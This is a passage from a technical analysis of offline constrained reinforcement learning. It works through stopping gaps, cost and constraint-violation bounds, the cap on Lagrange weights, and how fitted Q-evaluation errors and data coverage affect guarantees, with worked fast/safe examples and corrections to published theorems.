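The loop can fail to stop even when it has found the right mixture. Suppose FQI is perfect, but FQE estimates the objective cost of safe as 0.50 instead of 0.60 and gets everything else right. The weight settles around 1.6 as before, and the mixture approaches 20% fast, which is optimal. The mixture's estimated cost and the upper value both approach 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44. The average weight stays slightly above 1.6 because it started high, so FQI correctly returns safe for the lower value, which is about 0.50 − 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.42. The estimated gap approaches 0.02 and never drops below it, so the loop would never stop with ω = 0.01.

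The same error can have the opposite effect. If the average weight had approached 1.6 from below, FQI would have correctly returned fast, with a lower value of about 0.52. The gap would have been −0.08, and the published test would have stopped the loop.

Splitting the estimated gap shows whether more rounds are likely to help:

Γ̂ = average regret + [(1/T) Σ L̂(π_t,λ_t) − L̂(π̃,λ̂)].

The algorithm can compute both parts from numbers it already has. If every π_t minimised L̂ at λ_t, the bracket could not be positive. A positive bracket therefore means that, by the FQE estimates, π̃ would have been a better response than π_t in at least one round. In the example the regret goes to zero and the bracket stays at 0.44 − 0.42 = 0.02, so the remaining gap comes entirely from the disagreement between FQI and FQE. Running the loop for longer will not remove this gap, but a better regression method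 or more data might.

### The cost of a check

Half of the FQI and FQE runs in each round serve only to test the gap. Each run consists of K regressions on the whole log. With two constraints and K = 50, producing and evaluating a new policy takes one FQI run and three FQE runs, or 200 regressions, and testing the gap takes another 200.

Since π̃ affects neither the mixture nor the weights, the algorithm can skip a test without changing anything else. Testing every tenth round would reduce the average from 400 regressions per round to 220, but the algorithm could run up to nine unnecessary rounds before stopping.

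Using the stored policies can save more computation. Leaving π̃ out of the comparison can only raise the lower value, so the gap computed from stored policies alone is never larger than the repaired gap. If it exceeds ω, the full test would fail too, so the algorithm can skip FQI. In the fast/safe example with exact costs, where the two gaps are equal throughout, the algorithm would run the full test only once, at about round 830. That test would still be necessary because comparing stored policies cannot detect a better policy that the mixture lacks.

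### Choosing ω

For fair classification, Agarwal and colleagues recommend making the threshold proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of examples and α is 1/2 for most families of classifiers. Optimisation error then shrinks at the same rate as sampling error, and a smaller threshold would gain little. They let B grow like n^α for the same reason. The bound on the number of rounds then grows like n^(4α). When α = 1/2, this is n², so ten times as much data raises the bound by a factor of 100.

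Fairlearn uses the same idea by default, setting the threshold to a constant times the standard deviation of the first classifier's errors, divided by the square root of the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and an error rate of 20%, the standard deviation is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.004 times the constant.

Fairlearn's default limit is 50 rounds, while Agarwal and colleagues' theoretical bound for equal approval rates is about 2.6 billion rounds with the library's default cap of B = 100, two groups and a threshold of 0.01. Fairlearn relies instead on re-optimising the mixing probabilities with a linear program after each round. An offline learner could do the same with its stored FQE estimates, without extra regressions.

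The √n rule is harder to apply in offline reinforcement learning. It is meant to match the threshold to the other errors, but ε_I and ε_E also depend on which actions the log covers and on what the regression class can represent. Even with millions of logged transitions, ε_E can be large if the new policy reaches states and actions that are missing from the log.

Changing B does not avoid the floor either. The number of rounds in Theorem 4.1 depends on ω and B only through their ratio, so doubling both does not change it. But the evaluation part of the floor, 2(1+B)ε_E, also grows almost in proportion to B, so its ratio to B stays close to 2ε_E.

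A practical alternative to fixing ω in advance is to run the loop until the average regret is small compared with the rest of the gap, and then report the final gap. The loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds in case the gap never reaches the threshold. When Fairlearn hits its limit, it returns the mixture from the round with the smallest gap. Using this rule with the unrepaired gap would be risky offline, because the smallest gap may come from the round in which FQI returned its worst response.

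## From a small gap to bounds on cost and constraint violation

Let π* be the lowest-cost policy or mixture that meets every limit. A small gap bounds both how much higher the cost of π̂ can be than that of π* and how far π̂ can exceed the limits. Both bounds follow from a single inequality.

Suppose first that all values are exact. Let v be the largest amount by which π̂ exceeds any limit, or zero if it meets them all. The upper value is then C(π̂) + Bv. The lower value is at most C(π*):

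min_π L(π,λ̂) ≤ L(π*,λ̂) = C(π*) + λ̂·(G(π*) − τ) ≤ C(π*).

The first step holds because π* is one of the policies over which the minimum runs. The last holds because the weights are non-negative and π* exceeds no limit. Since Γ is the upper value minus the lower value,

C(π̂) + Bv ≤ C(π*) + Γ.

### The cost bound

The term Bv is never negative, so dropping it gives

C(π̂) − C(π*) ≤ Γ.

In the fast/safe example, the mixture with 15% fast and λ̂ = 1.5 has a gap of 0.040. Its cost is 0.54, which is 0.02 above the optimum of 0.52. The bound holds for any cap B, even one that is too low. It requires the dummy weight, because the upper value is at least C(π̂) only if every real weight can be zero.

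Keeping the term Bv gives a tighter bound, Γ − Bv, which equals C(π̂) minus the lower value. At 25% fast and λ̂ = 1.5, the penalty is 10 × 0.0125 = 0.125, which is the whole gap, so the tighter bound is zero. The mixture therefore costs no more than the best policy within the limit. It costs 0.02 less, which is possible only because it breaks the limit.

### The cost bound with estimated values

The algorithm stops when Γ̂ ≤ ω. Let ε_I be the amount by which L(π̃,λ̂) exceeds the true minimum, where π̃ is again FQI's policy for λ̂. Each line below uses one fact:

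C(π̂) ≤ Ĉ(π̂) + ε_E (FQE is off by at most ε_E)
≤ L̂_max + ε_E (the penalty is never negative)
≤ L̂(π̃,λ̂) + ω + ε_E (the stopping test)
≤ L(π̃,λ̂) + ω + (2+B)ε_E (the weights sum to at most B)
≤ min_π L(π,λ̂) + ω + ε_I + (2+B)ε_E (the definition of ε_I)
≤ C(π*) + ω + ε_I + (2+B)ε_E (the bound on the lower value).

Le and colleagues reach the same expression in their appendix by starting from the shortfalls of the policies π_t in the mixture and using ω as a bound on the average regret. The stopping test does not guarantee that bound. In the earlier example, the average regret was 0.14375 and the gap was 0.125, so a threshold of ω = 0.13 would stop the loop with the regret still above ω. The derivation above avoids this problem because it uses only the stopping test. It also needs FQI to perform well only in the final check. Poor policies from earlier rounds can raise the measured gap, but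 they add no error that the gap leaves out.

Two replacements can tighten the bounds using values the algorithm has already computed. The measured Γ̂ can replace ω, which helps when the loop stops with a gap well below the threshold. The sum of the final average weights, ‖λ̂‖₁, can replace B, because only those weights multiply the errors in Ĝ(π̃). With B = 10, ‖λ̂‖₁ = 1.5 and ε_E = 0.01, this second replacement reduces the evaluation term from 0.12 to 0.035.

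The shortfall ε_I is harder to deal with because the algorithm does not observe it. The clumsy policy had a shortfall of 0.125, which did not show up in the estimated gap of zero. Comparing with stored policies moves this amount into the repaired gap, and ε_I becomes the shortfall of the best policy in the comparison, which is zero. The sum of the gap and ε_I is unchanged, but the algorithm can now measure all of it.

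### Two bounds on the violation

Rearranging the first inequality gives

Bv ≤ Γ + C(π*) − C(π̂).

The difference C(π*) − C(π̂) is what π̂ saves by breaking the limits. If costs are non-negative and no policy has an expected discounted cost above C̄, the saving is at most C̄, so

v ≤ (C̄ + Γ)/B.

With C̄ = 1, B = 10 and a gap of 0.125, this crude bound is 0.1125, while the true violation is 0.0125. The mixture's constraint cost also happens to be 0.1125, but the bound is on the excess over the threshold, so it would allow a constraint cost of up to 0.2125. Even with a gap of zero, the bound is C̄/B = 0.1, so running the loop for longer cannot bring it to zero.

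Any policy known to meet the limits can tighten the bound on v, since C(π*) is at most that policy's cost. Safe costs 0.60 and the mixture costs 0.50, so v ≤ (0.125 + 0.60 − 0.50)/10 = 0.0225.

A bound that vanishes with the gap needs a limit on how much a policy can save per unit of violation. Strong duality supplies one. Let λ* be the optimal weights without a cap. No policy or mixture has a Lagrangian below C(π*) at these weights, and π̂ is no exception:

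C(π*) ≤ C(π̂) + λ*·(G(π̂) − τ) ≤ C(π̂) + ‖λ*‖₁ v.

The saving is therefore at most ‖λ*‖₁ v. In the example it is exactly 1.6 × 0.0125 = 0.02. Substituting it into the rearranged inequality gives Bv ≤ Γ + ‖λ*‖₁ v. When B is larger than ‖λ*‖₁, this becomes

v ≤ Γ/(B − ‖λ*‖₁).

In the example, the bound is 0.125/8.4 = 0.0149, close to the true value of 0.0125. The two differ because λ̂ = 1.5 is not optimal. With λ̂ = 1.6, the gap is 0.105 and the bound is exactly 0.0125.

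The denominator shows why a low cap is dangerous. Each unit of violation can lower the policy player's cost by up to ‖λ*‖₁ and adds at most B in penalties. If B is less than ‖λ*‖₁, the policy player can therefore benefit from breaking the limit. With B = 1, the all-fast policy had a gap of zero but exceeded the limit by 0.20. The sharper bound does not apply in this case because B − ‖λ*‖₁ is negative.

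These bounds use the true gap. With estimated values, the true gap is at most

Γ ≤ Γ̂ + ε_I + 2(1+B)ε_E,

because FQE errors can lower the estimated upper value and raise the estimated lower value by (1+B)ε_E each. Ignoring ε_I can turn the violation bound into a false promise. In the case of the clumsy policy, Γ̂ is zero, and putting zero into the sharper bound would imply that the mixture meets the limit. It exceeds the limit by 0.0125. Adding the shortfall of 0.125 restores the correct bound of 0.0149.

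### How large the optimal weights can be

The sharper bound depends on ‖λ*‖₁, which the algorithm does not know. Slater's condition gives a way to bound it. Suppose a policy π_s keeps every constraint cost at least φ below its limit. Its Lagrangian at λ* cannot be below C(π*), so

C(π*) ≤ C(π_s) + λ*·(G(π_s) − τ) ≤ C(π_s) − φ‖λ*‖₁,

and therefore

‖λ*‖₁ ≤ (C(π_s) − C(π*))/φ.

Large weights are needed only if staying well within the limits raises the cost a lot, or if no policy can stay far within them. Safe has a margin of φ = 0.05 and its cost is 0.08 above the optimum, so the bound is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, which is exactly λ*.

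An engineer does not know C(π*) either, but can replace it with a lower bound. If costs are non-negative, zero is a valid lower bound, but it gives 0.60/0.05 = 12, which exceeds the cap of 10 and is therefore too large to give a violation bound. The lower value of the gap works much better. It is 0.500 at λ̂ = 1.5, which gives ‖λ*‖₁ ≤ 0.10/0.05 = 2 and a violation bound of 0.125/8 = 0.0156. These numbers all come from the final check and from one policy with a known margin. If they are estimated, each needs an allowance for error. φ needs it most, because an error of 0.01 in a margin of 0.05 changes the bound on ‖λ*‖₁ by about a quarter.

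On the frozen lake, the objective differs by at most 1 between any two policies. If some policy never enters a hole, it has a margin of 0.1, so ‖λ*‖₁ is at most 10. Le and colleagues' cap of 30 would then be high enough, and a true gap of 0.1 would limit the violation to 0.1/(30 − 10) = 0.005. The crude bound would be 1.1/30, or about 0.037.

### What Theorem 4.4 proves

The main guarantee in the paper, Theorem 4.4, combines a cost bound of the form derived above with this bound on the constraints:

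G(π̂) ≤ τ + 2(V̄ + ω)/B + evaluation error, where V̄ = C̄ + BḠ.

Le and colleagues conclude that the constraints will be approximately satisfied when B and the number of FQE and FQI iterations are large enough and the regression error is small enough. The printed formula does not support this. Writing out V̄ gives

2(V̄ + ω)/B = 2C̄/B + 2Ḡ + 2ω/B.

The middle term does not depend on B, ω or the data. If Ḡ bounds the whole discounted constraint cost, as it does in the appendix, no policy can exceed a non-negative limit by more than Ḡ. Every policy, including one chosen at random, therefore satisfies a guarantee that the excess is at most 2Ḡ plus something positive. On the frozen lake, where Ḡ = 1, the resulting upper bound on the probability of falling in would be greater than 2.

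With Ḡ as a single-step bound, the formula could rule out some very large violations, but it would never fall below 2Ḡ, no matter how large B became.

The error is in the last step of the theorem's proof. Lemma C.2 in the appendix shows that the estimated excess is at most 2(C̄ + ω)/B, which does shrink as B grows. The last step then replaces C̄ with the larger V̄, apparently to write both halves of the result with the same constant. Keeping C̄ fixes the theorem.

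The bound in Lemma C.2 is about twice as loose as necessary. The proof counts ω twice because it applies the stopping condition once for each player. The argument follows Agarwal and colleagues, whose violation bound is (1 + 2ν)/B. They need the factor of two on ν because ν bounds only the larger of the two players' gains, whereas ω already bounds their sum. The factor of two on C̄ arises because the proof allows the objective to range from −C̄ to C̄, although the paper defines costs as non-negative.

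The lemma also assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints according to the FQE estimates, which may not hold even if a policy truly satisfies them. If FQE put the constraint cost of safe at 0.11 instead of 0.05, every policy in the example would seem to break the limit and the lemma would not apply. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by loosening each limit to allow for sampling error, so that the true optimum very probably passes the estimated test. The bounds derived above avoid it by comparing π̂ with the true costs of π*.

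Ignoring evaluation error, the bounds on the violation compare as follows for the mixture with 25% fast, when λ̂ = 1.5, B = 10, ω = 0.125 and C̄ = Ḡ = 1.

| Bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.4 as printed | 2(V̄ + ω)/B | 2.225 |
| Lemma C.2 | 2(C̄ + ω)/B | 0.225 |
| Crude bound | (C̄ + Γ)/B | 0.1125 |
| Crude bound, using the cost of safe | (Γ + 0.60 − 0.50)/B | 0.0225 |
| Sharper bound, with ‖λ*‖₁ ≤ 2 | Γ/(B − 2) | 0.0156 |
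| Sharper bound, with ‖λ*‖₁ = 1.6 | Γ/(B − 1.6) | 0.0149 |
| True violation | G(π̂) − τ | 0.0125 |

### Choosing B

Raising B tightens every useful bound on the violation but increases the effect of evaluation error on the cost bound. The table shows both effects in the fast/safe example for a fixed gap of 0.1 and an evaluation error of 0.01.

| B | Crude violation bound | Sharper violation bound | (2+B)ε_E in the cost bound |
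|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.220 | 0.029 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 1.02 |

Going from B = 2 to B = 10 is clearly worthwhile. Beyond B = 10, the sharper bound is close to the evaluation error, so increasing B further adds little safety. At B = 100, the evaluation term alone exceeds the range of the objective. The sample size in Theorem 4.4 also grows with the fourth power of V̄, so doubling B can multiply the data required by almost 16.

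If the average weights end up small, using ‖λ̂‖₁ in the evaluation term removes much of the penalty for a high cap B, but an engineer has to choose B before seeing the weights.

Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, choose B from the Slater margin. They maximise rewards and scale all values to lie between 0 and 1, so a strictly feasible policy can be at most 1 worse than the optimum and ‖λ*‖₁ is at most 1/φ. Setting

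B = 1 + 1/φ

leaves B − ‖λ*‖₁ at 1 or more. The violation is then no larger than the gap, and one small number limits both suboptimality and violation. Their algorithm differs from the 2019 one and does not use FQE, but their proof of this step is the sharper argument above.

The rule is conservative. In the fast/safe example, it gives B = 21, although B = 2.6 would be enough to leave a difference of 1. It also requires a known margin. If the learner knows only that the problem is feasible, Ko and colleagues suggest relaxing the limits by φ to create a margin, but a policy that satisfies the relaxed limits may exceed the original ones by φ.

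A theorem in their appendix, for a learner that knows the data distribution, divides by B alone. In the notation used here, it gives the simpler bound v ≤ 2Γ/B. The last step of the proof requires an upper bound on C(π*) − C(π̂), the saving from breaking the limits, but it uses the cost bound, which is an upper bound on C(π̂) − C(π*). The result holds when B is at least 2‖λ*‖₁ and can fail when B is smaller. For example, with B = 2, λ̂ = 1.6 and the all-fast policy, the gap is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08. The simpler bound is then also 0.08, but the violation is 0.20, which equals the sharper bound of 0.08/0.4.

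The sharper bound also changes how B should grow with the data. Agarwal and colleagues let B grow like √n for most classifiers, because their violation bound contains a 1/B term that would not vanish otherwise. If some classifier satisfies the constraints by a margin that does not shrink with n, a constant B above ‖λ*‖₁ is enough, and the bound on the number of rounds grows like n instead of n². Under exact parity between groups, the only slack is the sampling allowance, which shrinks like 1/√n, so the Slater bound on the weights grows like √n.

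A finished run can also show that the cap B is too low. If the average weights sum to almost B and the estimated excess is still positive, the weight player can't raise the penalty any further. This happened with the all-fast policy at B = 1, and the remedy there is a higher cap. The same pattern appears if FQE estimates the constraint value of safe at 0.11. The weight then climbs towards 10, the loop returns safe, and the gap approaches zero with an estimated excess of 0.01. A higher cap would not help in this case, because no policy looks feasible.

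### Reading safety from the constraint estimate

After the loop has stopped, there is a much shorter way to bound the constraint cost:

G(π̂) ≤ Ĝ(π̂) + ε_E.

This follows from the definition of ε_E. The estimate for the mixture is an average of the estimates for its members, so its error is no larger than the largest of theirs. The bound requires no Slater margin, no lower limit on B and no assumption about FQI. It holds in every round, even when the gap is still large. Le and colleagues use the same step in their proof, but then replace the known value Ĝ(π̂) with the bound from Lemma C.2.

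If ε_E is 0.01 and the estimates happen to be exact, the mixture with 15% fast has Ĝ = 0.0875, so its constraint cost is at most 0.0975 and it is certified safe. The mixture with 25% fast has Ĝ = 0.1125, so its constraint cost is at least 0.1025 and it certainly breaks the limit. Deriving a violation bound from the gap would be needlessly indirect. The penalty in the gap is B times the estimated excess, so the derivation would multiply a known number by B, add the errors of FQI and of a second policy, and divide by roughly B again.

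The gap is useful for safety mainly before a run, as assurance that a loop with a small enough threshold will not stop at a policy that badly violates the constraints. After the run, the most useful part of the gap is the lower value, which bounds C(π*) from below. Any log-based evaluation of π̂ can estimate the mixture's cost, but this bound is needed to show that no other policy within the limits has a much lower cost. The gap is therefore mainly a certificate of near-optimality, and reporting Ĉ(π̂) minus the lower value and Ĝ(π̂) − τ separately is more informative than reporting their weighted sum.

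To make the returned mixture pass the direct test, an engineer can run the loop with a tighter limit τ − δ, where δ covers the evaluation error and any remaining estimated excess. The Slater policy shows what this costs. Mixing π* with π_s, with a share of δ/φ for π_s, lowers every constraint cost to τ − δ or less, so the optimal cost rises by at most

(δ/φ)(C(π_s) − C(π*)).

With δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032. The new optimum is a mixture with 12% fast, which has G = 0.08 and C = 0.552, exactly 0.032 more than before. Agarwal and colleagues loosen their limits instead of tightening them. Loosening keeps the true optimum available but allows a larger violation, while tightening protects the limit but raises the cost.

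### The mixture and its members

All of these guarantees, and the constraint itself, apply to the average over the random choice of policy at the start of each episode. Under the optimal mixture in the example, one episode in five uses the fast policy, with G = 0.30. If each episode is a different car journey or a different patient, one in five faces three times the stated limit, and neither a smaller gap nor a larger log would change this.

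The guarantee also assumes a new draw for every episode. An operator who draws once and keeps the result for a year has a 20% chance of running fast all year.

Many operators would prefer a single policy to a mixture, and Le and colleagues suggest choosing the mixture's best member according to its FQE estimates. The guarantee does not cover that policy, even when the values are exact and the gap is zero. In the example, fast breaks the limit and safe costs 0.08 more than the optimum, so neither satisfies both bounds, although the mixture does. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a single classifier may be less accurate or modestly exceed the limits, but the excess can be more than modest, as it is for fast.

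Agarwal and colleagues note that, at an exact saddle point, every member of the optimal mixture is a best response to the optimal weights, so all members have the same Lagrangian at λ*. A member that stays below the limit therefore costs more than the optimum by exactly λ* times its slack. For safe, the extra cost is 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.08. A member with almost no slack is nearly optimal by itself, but nothing in the loop favors producing one.

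An engineer can still certify a single policy, with the same two tests applied to that policy instead of the mixture. The policy π_t is safe if Ĝ(π_t) + ε_E is at most τ for every constraint. Its extra cost over the optimum is at most

Ĉ(π_t) − L̂(π̃,λ̂) + ε_I + (2 + ‖λ̂‖₁)ε_E.

With exact values and λ̂ = 1.5, this bound for safe is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, against a true extra cost of 0.08.

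## Evaluation error and data coverage

Every bound on the returned mixture contains the evaluation error ε_E. Each of FQE's K regressions builds on the previous one, so errors carry over between rounds. Their effect on the final estimate depends on which states and actions the evaluated policy visits and how much logged data covers them.

### From regression errors to a value error

Write T^πQ for one exact Bellman update of a function Q: the immediate cost plus γ times the expected value of Q at the next state, where π picks the action. In round k, a perfect regression would return T^πQ_{k−1}. The actual regression returns Q_k, so its error is

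e_k = T^πQ_{k−1} − Q_k.

An exact update leaves the true Q-function Q^π unchanged. Therefore

Q^π − Q_k = γP^π(Q^π − Q_{k−1}) + e_k,

where P^π replaces a function's value at a state and action by its expected value one step later under π. Substituting repeatedly, down to round zero, gives the recursion behind Le and colleagues' analysis of FQE:

Q^π − Q_K = Σ_{j=0}^{K−1} γ^j (P^π)^j e_{K−j} + γ^K (P^π)^K (Q^π − Q_0).

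The last regression's error counts in full at the first step of the episode. The previous regression's error is weighted by γ and counts at the second step, and each earlier regression adds another factor of γ and another step. Errors affect the estimate only at states and actions that π reaches.

In the earlier three-state example, the policy goes slow in state 1, moves to state 2 half the time and goes fast there. If that probability of one half is correct, the policy's constraint cost is 2.8, which is over the limit of 2.5. If the regression estimates the cost of going fast in state 2 as 3.3 instead of 4, the error of 0.7 lowers the estimated constraint cost by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315, to 2.485, and the policy appears to meet the limit. An error in the estimated cost of going slow in state 2, however large, would not affect the policy's estimated constraint cost, because the policy never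 goes slow there.

Regression keeps errors small on average over the logged data, but the average that matters here is over the states and actions the policy visits. Let μ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and ‖e‖_μ the root-mean-square error under μ. Even when ‖e‖_μ is 0.01, the error can be 0.7 at a pair that makes up one row in 5,000. If the policy visits that pair half the time, the damage is the same as in the example.

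The proof therefore needs a limit on how much more often the policy visits any state and action than the data do. Let d_j be the distribution of the state and action after j steps of π, and β^π(j) the largest value of the ratio d_j/μ. The mean of e² under d_j is then at most β^π(j) times its mean under μ. Applying this to every term of the recursion gives

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ √β^π · ε/(1 − γ) + γ^K C̄,

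where ε is the largest ‖e_k‖_μ and β^π = (1 − γ) Σ γ^j β^π(j) is a discounted average of the ratios. The last term assumes that FQE starts from zero and that no expected discounted cost exceeds C̄.

### Theorem 4.2 term by term

The guarantee that Le and colleagues state for FQE has the same structure but larger constants. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ γ^{1/2}/(1 − γ)^{3/2} · [√β_μ (2d_F + ε) + 2γ^{K/2}C̄/(1 − γ)^{1/2}].

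Here ε is the regression error due to finite data, and it shrinks like 1/√n. The inherent Bellman error d_F measures how far one exact update can take a function out of the regression class, and more data do not reduce it. The final term accounts for stopping after K rounds. With γ = 0.95 and C̄ = 1, this term takes 440 rounds to fall below 0.01, although the actual error from stopping is at most 0.95^K, which is below 0.01 after 90 rounds.

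The coefficient β_μ measures coverage. For each number of steps m, let β_μ(m) be the largest ratio d/μ that any sequence of m policies can produce, with a different policy allowed at every step. Then

β_μ = (1 − γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} β_μ(m).

The weights add up to 1, so β_μ is a weighted average, over future steps, of the worst case across all possible behaviour. This definition suits FQI because its greedy policy can change in every round, so its errors propagate through a sequence of different policies. FQE follows one policy throughout, so it needs only β^π. Le and colleagues note in their proof that the assumption is stronger than FQE requires.

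The difference between β_μ and β^π is large even in good conditions. β_μ is at least the number of actions, because a policy can visit some state at least as often as the data do and choose the action that is rarest in the data there. In the car-racing experiment, which has 12 discrete actions, β_μ is therefore at least 12. β^π can be 1 if the data come from π itself and its distribution of visits is the same at every step.

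Le and colleagues show that β_μ is at most LM if no policy visits any state more than L times as often as it appears in the data, and the earlier controller takes every action with probability above 1/M in every state. In a finite Markov decision process, β_μ is finite only if the data distribution gives some probability to every state and action that a policy can reach. Le and colleagues omit this condition when they write that β_μ is finite in any finite Markov decision process, but the definition in their appendix makes β_μ infinite when the condition fails.

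### How many samples the bound requires

At γ = 0.95, the multiplier γ^{1/2}/(1 − γ)^{3/2} is about 87. It is the product of 1/(1 − γ) = 20, which is the sum of the discount factors, and √(γ/(1 − γ)) ≈ 4.4, which appears only because the proof replaces an ordinary discounted average of the ratios with β_μ.

Take the most favourable case, with d_F = 0, C̄ = 1 and, although no problem with a choice of actions allows it, β_μ = 1. Ignoring the leftover term, an evaluation error of 0.01 requires a regression error of ε = 0.01/87 ≈ 0.000115. The explicit sample size in the appendix is

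n ≥ 24 · 214 · C̄⁴/ε²,

multiplied by logarithmic factors. This comes to about 4 × 10¹¹ transitions. For a regression class of dimension 10, the logarithms raise it to about 10¹⁴. The car-racing log has about 94,000.

Using the single-policy bound, with its multiplier of 20, reduces the first figure to about 2 × 10¹⁰. The fourth power of C̄ also depends partly on the choice of units. An engineer can divide all costs by C̄, run the same regressions with a rescaled class, and multiply the answer by C̄. The required accuracy becomes ε/C̄ and the largest value becomes 1, so the sample size grows with C̄² instead of C̄⁴. With step costs of up to 1 and γ = 0.95, C̄ is 20, and rescaling cuts the requirement by a factor of 400. With the same rescaling, doubling B in Theorem 4.4 requires almost 4 times the data instead of almost 16 times.

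The error bound for FQI is much worse, with a multiplier in Theorem 4.3 of 2γ/(1 − γ)³, or 15,200 at γ = 0.95. Under the same favourable assumptions, keeping the best-response shortfall to 0.01 requires about 10¹⁶ transitions before logarithmic factors.

FQE's actual error may be well below this bound, because the bound has to hold for every decision process and every regression class of the given size, and each step of the proof is loose. If an operator could run the policy, about 18,000 episodes would be enough to estimate a cost between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. FQE on a well-covered log may need a number closer to this than to 10¹¹. But Theorem 4.2 does not give a useful value of ε_E for a real log, because the error cannot exceed C̄ and the bound is far larger than C̄ at any realistic n.

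The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales. Halving the statistical part of the error requires four times the data, and if the coverage coefficient doubles, keeping that part the same size requires twice the data. The 1/ε² rate improved on the 1/ε⁴ that Le and colleagues quote for earlier analyses of related algorithms.

### Sharper analyses of evaluation

Later work has tightened both the dependence on the horizon and the measure of coverage. For episodes of T steps with rewards between −1 and 1 at each step, *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation* (Wang, Qi and Wong, 2024) proves an error bound of order T^{1.5}√(κ/n) for n logged episodes, plus terms that shrink faster with n. If the regression class can also represent the ratio between the policy's visits and the data's, the order falls to T/√n.

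In the discounted setting, 1/(1 − γ) roughly plays the role of T. With step costs of up to 1, the bound in Theorem 4.2 grows as (1/(1 − γ))^3.5, or (1/(1 − γ))^2.5 after rescaling. The first result of Wang and colleagues grows as T² when data are counted per transition instead of per episode. They do not specify the constants, so the required sample size cannot be calculated from their theorem, which gives only a rate.

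At each step, their coefficient κ compares a function's squared average under the target policy alone with its mean square in the data, for the worst function in the regression class. But the theorem also assumes that the data density is bounded away from zero at every state and action, which excludes data distributions that miss some state-action pairs. In their simulation, the error grew roughly in proportion to the horizon T, for T between 20 and 200 and up to 2,000 episodes. In the main plots, the target policy is the same as the one that produced the data, so they show the effect of the horizon without any distribution shift.

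Measuring coverage relative to the regression class can make a large difference. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare several such measures. The crudest is the largest density ratio between the policy's discounted visits and the data. If the Q-function is linear in a list of features φ and the class is Bellman-complete, a much smaller number is enough:

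C_lin = (φ^π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ^π,

where φ^π is the average feature vector under the policy and Σ is the average of φφᵀ in the data.

Suppose a car makes a single decision, its speed, and the constraint cost is a linear function of speed. Half of the log is at speed 1 and half at speed 3. A policy that drives at speed 2 has an infinite density ratio, because no row has that speed. With the features (1, speed), C_lin is 1, the same as if every row were at speed 2. It rises to 5 for speed 4 and 65 for speed 10, as the policy moves further outside the logged range. These values are useful only if the cost is in fact linear. If the danger begins abruptly above speed 3, the estimate for speed 4 will be wrong no matter how long the log is.

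Amortila and colleagues analyze a different estimator, which solves directly for the linear Q-function. For large enough n, they bound its error by a constant times C̄/(1 − γ) · √(C_φ log(1/δ)/n), where C_φ is a related coefficient. With γ = 0.95, C̄ = C_φ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 12 million transitions, less than a thousandth of 2 × 10¹⁰.

As with the car's speed, assumptions about the shape of the Q-function can make up for missing data even when density ratios do not exist. Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, consider actions such as a radiation-intensity map, where a small error on the logged actions does not guarantee a small error on the actions a learned policy picks. For smooth policies and suitable regression classes, they bound the second error by a constant times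 a power of the first. In one example the power is 8/9, even though every action the policy can choose lies some distance from every logged action.

*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (Van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) weights each row in the regression by how often the target policy visits that state and action relative to how often they appear in the data. This makes FQE more stable, but the method still requires the data to cover the target policy, because reweighting cannot supply rows for a state and action that have none.

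### The combination lock

Coverage can collapse quickly, as in a standard example that Le and colleagues use to show what their assumption excludes. The states form a chain from 1 to N. Going right moves the agent one state along, and going left sends it back to state 1. Something of interest happens only at state N.

Suppose N = 20 and an earlier controller chose its direction by tossing a fair coin. An attempt reaches the end only if the coin comes up "right" 19 times in a row, which happens once in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 attempts. On average, the log contains one arrival for about every million moves, and each extra state doubles the number of moves required.

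If we put a hazard with a constraint cost of 1 at the end of the chain, the policy that always goes right enters it on its nineteenth move. With γ = 0.95, the policy's discounted constraint cost is 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40. A log of 100,000 attempts has an 83% chance of containing none that reach the hazard. From such a log, FQE with a separate entry for every state and action, all starting at zero, estimates the policy's cost as exactly zero, even though every row in the log is correct and every regression fits its targets perfectly.

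The lock also shows the difference between the two kinds of coverage. The always-left policy's only move is going left in state 1, which makes up about a quarter of the log. Its density ratio is 4, and FQE can evaluate it from a few hundred rows. But β_μ is over 800,000 for this policy too, because it is defined over all sequences of policies, including the one that always goes right. A bound based on β_μ would therefore be equally uninformative for both policies.

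### A hazard that the log does not contain

Missing coverage is most harmful in the constrained loop, because the estimated gap can be zero while the true gap is large. In the fast/safe problem, fast has C = 0.20 and G = 0.30, safe has C = 0.60 and G = 0.05, the limit is 0.10 and B = 10. Suppose that 0.18 of fast's constraint cost comes from a single bend, which it takes at a speed the earlier controller never used there. The log therefore has no row for that speed at that bend, and FQE estimates G(fast) as 0.12. All its other estimates are exact.

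The estimated Lagrangians are then 0.20 + 0.02λ for fast and 0.60 − 0.05λ for safe. They cross at λ = 5.71 instead of 1.6. FQI learns from the same log, so it returns fast below this weight and safe above it. The loop settles at 71% fast, where the estimated constraint cost equals the limit.

| At 71% fast and λ̂ = 5.71 | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Objective cost of the mixture | 0.314 | 0.314 |
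| Constraint cost of the mixture | 0.100 | 0.229 |
| Upper value | 0.314 | 1.600 |
| Lower value | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Gap | 0 | 1.286 |

The mixture exceeds the limit by 0.129, so its true upper value is 0.314 + 10 × 0.129 = 1.60. The true gap is about 1.29, ten times the gap of the 25% mixture in the earlier example. The loop still stops at any positive threshold and returns a policy with more than twice the permitted constraint cost.

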